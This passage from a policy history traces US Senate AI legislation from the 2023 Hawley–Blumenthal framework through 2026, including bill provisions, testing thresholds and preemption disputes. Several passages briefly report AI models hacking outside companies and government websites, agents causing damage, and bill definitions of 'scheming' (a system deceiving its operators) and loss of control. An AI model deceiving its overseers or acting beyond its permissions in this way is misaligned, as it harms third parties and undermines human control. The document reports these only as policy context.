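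The Thune–Klobuchar bill gave senators who wanted some regulation a milder choice than the framework. A Republican leader backed it, and it went to a committee on which both sponsors served. Klobuchar had praised the framework in September, so she evidently did not think that supporting one meant opposing the other. The bill may have drawn attention away from licensing, but if it had been the version the Senate wanted, it should have advanced further.

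The election bill is an even better test because it was narrow and urgent. Klobuchar and Hawley introduced it with the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Susan Collins more than a year before the presidential election. Klobuchar chaired the Rules Committee, which had to consider it. She told the September hearing that people in both parties had already been targets of fake content.

The difficulty was free speech. At the same hearing, Klobuchar acknowledged that the Constitution protects satire, and Blumenthal said that banning anything in public debate risked violating the First Amendment. William Dally of Nvidia thought a ban would set "a dangerous precedent" and preferred disclosure. Smith gave the example of a real video of a candidate's speech that someone had altered with AI. He was nervous about companies acting as censors by taking it down, but thought labelling it was probably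 reasonable. A senator could therefore oppose this bill for reasons unrelated to licensing.

The STOP CSAM Act did not regulate AI development either, and it had already received the committee review that Cruz said the Section 230 bill lacked. The Hill's *Democrat blocks request to strip tech companies of legal immunity* reported that the bill had overwhelming bipartisan support in committee but then "sat in limbo for months". According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), Hawley asked for unanimous consent on 6 February 2024, a week after technology executives had testified about the abuse of children online. He said, "Let's take the work we've done, let's put it on the floor," but a Democrat objected.

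These cases show that strict licensing cannot be the whole explanation. It may still have hurt the framework's chances, since a stricter bill would have faced the same obstacles and others besides. The Thune–Klobuchar bill and the election bill got through committee. It is unknown whether the framework would have, because the senators never gave a committee a text to vote on.

Disputes over jurisdiction also explain only part of why no bill followed. In April 2024 Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for consumer privacy, who controlled the agendas of the committees that mattered most, agreed on a draft American Privacy Rights Act. By Cantwell's hearing on privacy and AI on 11 July, House Republican leaders had opposed the bill, and Miller (2024), in *Transcript*, described it as "seemingly squashed". Republicans controlled the House throughout 2023 and 2024,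 so a Senate licensing bill would also have needed their leaders' cooperation.

### The executive order, lobbying and the election

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, he required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. This requirement, which was closer to registration than to licensing, initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

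Biden's executive order may have made legislation seem less urgent. But he could not use it to change Section 230 or give injured people a new right to sue, and a later president could cancel it. It also did not stop senators from introducing AI bills, since Thune and Klobuchar introduced theirs about two weeks after he signed it. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley has publicly linked the order to their own delay.

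Hawley blamed lobbying more than anything else. In June 2023 he told Axios that he was "very concerned" about a repeat of the campaigns that had defeated social media bills. After Cruz's objection in December, he said that the voices of working people were "completely drowned out on tech issues" in the Senate and told his colleagues to look at what companies spent on lobbying. He did not give a figure, and a total would not show whether lobbying had changed a senator's mind about this issue, because it would include spending on every other issue too.

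Companies took different public positions. Kang expected the technology industry to resist the framework and named IBM and Google, while Microsoft and OpenAI supported licensing. The best-documented campaign was the letter against the Section 230 bill, and some of its signatories were civil liberties groups with no AI products to protect. Cruz shared one of their concerns, that weakening Section 230 would lead to more censorship, but he had worked on the subject for years and may not have needed persuading. Lobbying probably made an already difficult bill harder to pass, but the evidence does not support Hawley's stronger suggestion that it was the main reason for the Senate's inaction.

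The Senate also had little time. On the day Cruz objected, John Cornyn, a Texas Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, complained about the Senate's unfinished work. According to the Congressional Record, he listed government funding deadlines on 19 January and 2 February, and the expiry of an aviation law on 8 March and a surveillance law on 19 April. He expected the backlog to fill the first four months of 2024. "Legislating only gets harder as the election approaches," he said. Cornyn was blaming the Democrats who ran the Senate, but Congress could not easily ignore the deadlines.

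The election explains the lack of progress in 2024 better than it explains the missed deadline in 2023. It should also have helped the bill on election deepfakes, which would have been most useful before the vote. That bill's failure suggests that urgency alone could not get a bill passed. Sponsors also needed either the agreement of every senator or floor time, which Senate leaders were reluctant to give to a contested bill.

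Hawley kept pressing for lawsuits as a remedy in the meantime, although he saw their limits. At a subcommittee hearing in January 2024, he asked what someone could do if AI were used to manipulate their image and ruin their reputation. "Go file a legal suit?" he said, in remarks his office published in *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans' Work Products & Images*. "Most people don't have money for that." This was a good argument for the other half of the framework, an oversight body that could act on behalf of people who couldn't afford to sue, but he and Blumenthal ended the year without a bill to create one.

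## The senators' later bills and how the framework is judged now

On 29 September 2025, two years after publishing the framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on the oversight of advanced AI. Republicans controlled Congress by then, and Hawley was the lead sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), numbered S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models for seven years and advise Congress on permanent rules. It would not require anyone to hold a licence.

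### How the 2025 bill would work

The bill applies to AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 executive order. It would impose duties on anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system, and on developers who take steps to start a training run. Ossoff had asked in 2023 whether the rules should apply to training or only to release, and the bill applies them to both.

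Developers would have to take part in the department's testing programme and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include code, training data and the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone would need them to run a copy. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties. The bill defines deployment as providing access to a model outside the developer's custody and expressly includes open-source releases, which the framework had not mentioned. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

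The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. Its testers would try to bypass each model's safeguards, using teams as skilled as real attackers, and would arrange independent assessments where feasible. They would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, serious damage to civil liberties, competition or labour markets, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it.

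Some of these definitions are too broad to be useful. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that replied in English after its operator told it to use French would qualify. The department would have to narrow the term to produce meaningful figures.

After testing, the developer would receive a report on the risks. But the bill does not make release depend on the results, so a company that cooperated fully could lawfully release a model that had done very badly in testing. The framework had much the same gap. Under the bill, the department might gain some power to delay a release by treating unfinished testing as a failure to participate, but the bill does not define participation, and a company could dispute that interpretation in court.

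Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. If setting up the programme took the full 90 days, that would leave about nine months for testing. The plan would have to include recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, along with any changes to federal agencies or funding that permanent oversight might need, which could include a new agency. Congress would not have to adopt the plan. The secretary would update it every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

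The bill goes well beyond the framework by requiring the department to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, work alone for long periods and perhaps change itself in ways that escape human control.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
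|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Sophisticated general-purpose" models and models for high-risk uses | Models above 10²⁶ training operations |
| Before release | Register and, on the stricter reading, get a licence | Take part in federal testing and supply information on request |
| Licensing | The first demand | A subject for the department's recommendations |
| Who oversees | A new independent body | The Department of Energy, with a new agency as a later option |
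| Penalty | None specified | At least $1 million a day |
| Results | Public database of models and incidents | Classified testing, with reports to developers and a plan for Congress |
| New right to sue | Yes | No |

The bill puts testing first and leaves any power to refuse models for later, as some critics of licensing had preferred in 2023. It would also give the government much better access to models than registration alone would. But the public would learn less, because the bill has no equivalent of the framework's database, which would have let outsiders see what had gone wrong.

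The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, where it had also sent Blumenthal and Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023. Ted Cruz, who had blocked the earlier bill, now chaired the committee.

### Would GPT-4 have been covered?

GPT-4 was the framework's example of a general-purpose model whose developer should register. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about a fifth of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch rates the estimate as low-precision, but the true figure would have to be nearly five times as high for the bill to cover GPT-4. Facial recognition, the framework's example of a high-risk use, would almost certainly fall outside the bill too.

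Exempting GPT-4 was defensible by September 2025, when it was two and a half years old and developers had released stronger models, but the threshold missed some of those too. Epoch puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, below the threshold at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was well above it at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was probably above it too, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch calls that figure speculative.

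Epoch also found that GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's. If both findings are right, OpenAI's flagship model was exempt when the bill was introduced. Epoch adds that GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. The senators did not specify whether experiments count, so a company near the threshold might be able to choose the counting method that suits it.

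A few years later the department could instead have more models than it can test. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The department would need many more testers or a higher threshold. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing another bill.

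The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the framework, argued in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that the law needed specific criteria for which systems require a licence. It also argued that the oversight body should adjust these criteria over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing. The 2025 bill has a specific criterion but makes it very difficult to adjust.

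### The other parts of the framework

Congress did enact a version of the framework's proposal on sexual deepfakes. In May 2025, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar had sponsored. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It is narrower than what Blumenthal and Hawley wanted because it places no duties on the companies whose models produce the images and gives victims no new right to sue.

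Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products, so an injured person could sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn. Hartzog had recommended much the same approach at the 2023 hearing. This approach also gives courts clearer guidance than the framework's phrase "cognizable harms", because judges have long experience deciding whether a product's design is defective.

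A year later Hawley turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. AI companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. Hawley told a hearing on 30 September 2026 that if a recklessly made agent shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He and Chris Murphy, Blumenthal's fellow Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

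Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that existing law might not be enough. He said courts can apply ordinary negligence rules to new technology and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices, but some hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. Hawley's plan was milder and focused on reckless design and deployment.

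Lawmakers had not settled the question by that autumn. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat had proposed another draft bill to help injured people sue AI developers.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would require companies to check users' ages and ban them from offering minors AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. Chatbots would also have to tell users regularly that they are not human. The framework had asked only for "strict limits" for children, whereas the bill would set an age limit for the products that worried the senators most.

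### The dispute over state laws

By 2025 preemption, which the framework had left open, had become one of the main obstacles to a federal AI law. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the Republicans' budget bill. Fewer senators opposed preemption itself than voted for removal. Cruz had championed the moratorium and voted to remove it once its defeat was clear, and many senators were rejecting a ban on state rules without federal rules to replace them.

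Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It combined federal duties for developers with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had passed a safety bill for frontier models only weeks before.

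In July the two representatives introduced the part on frontier models separately, as the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. These duties resemble the conditions the 2023 framework attached to a licence, but the bill would not require a licence. The sponsors had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments, and the consumer group Public Knowledge supported the result, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July.

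Preemption still divided Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups went further in a coalition letter of 16 September from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. That would protect stronger state laws, but companies would not get a single set of rules, the main benefit they hope to get from a federal law.

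### September 2026

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on the 2025 bill. They argued that recent hacking by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

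Compulsory access to model weights and a fine of $1 million a day go far beyond voluntary testing, but Hawley made the bill sound modest. He said the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it and firm it up", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He may have been trying to reassure Republicans, whose president called the danger from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also thought companies could regulate themselves.

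A more powerful group of senators, Thune (now the majority leader), Klobuchar and Cruz, was working on a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted to legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

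On this point the draft went further than the bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, which includes no explicit power to stop a model because it is dangerous. The draft still differed from licensing, because a company could go ahead unless the government acted in time. Cruz was involved even though he had objected in 2023 to a "very heavy hand" in regulating AI. But the senators had not published any text, and they were still debating how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

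By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He expected no markup before the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. He had already cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

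Senators also tried to pass narrower bills by unanimous consent. John Kennedy, who had predicted "baby steps" in 2023, planned to seek it for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that the companies themselves would control. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, which Belmore (2026) cited in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

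The same day, AI executives met Trump and Johnson at the White House and signed a commitment to certain safety values. Under the document, each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and should adopt the listed "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Blumenthal had criticised the voluntary commitments of July 2023 for the same weakness. At Hawley's hearing the next day, he urged support for the testing bill, but most of the subcommittee's Republicans stayed closer to Trump's position and stressed competition with China.

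### After the midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published on 19 November. With 56 seats, they would need four Republican votes to end debate on a bill, compared with nine in 2023. But Trump could still veto any AI bill that Congress passed.

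AI quickly became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer, promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and stronger export controls (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). All three have counterparts in the 2023 framework, but Giella does not mention licences as part of the plan. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for a plan they could start on their first day. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves without human direction.

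Hickenlooper also proposed a Senate select committee on AI, an idea that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had raised in September, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how best to set up guardrails quickly.

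A single committee could ease the jurisdictional disputes that a bill based on the framework would have faced, but how much it would help depends on its powers. Hickenlooper wrote that the new committee could "complement" the existing ones. If it could only hold hearings and advise, the existing committees would still have to divide up any large bill.

### Judgements of the 2023 framework

The debate over AI law in 2026 was mostly about newer bills, and people's opinions of those bills don't establish what they thought of the framework. This is also true of its sponsors. When Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for action that autumn, Axios and Roll Call quoted them on testing and liability, not on licences. They may have left compulsory licensing out of their own bill because they accepted that the government should learn to test models first, or because they still wanted licences but decided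 that the Senate would not pass them.

Supporters of regulation were asking for much of what the framework contained. The coalition that signed ARI's letter wanted compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, not companies. It also wanted more examination of models before companies use them internally, which a licence to release would not cover. The signatories did not mention the 2023 plan or ask for licences, so their letter shows that some of the framework's aims are still popular with campaigners, but not what they think of its design.

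Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that Schumer made "a consequential mistake" in 2023 by doing much of the Senate's AI work in private. They had already made this complaint to him in June 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley had questioned their witnesses in public, so on this point the criticism supports their approach. It does not show that openness would have produced a law, since their public hearings did not lead to one either.
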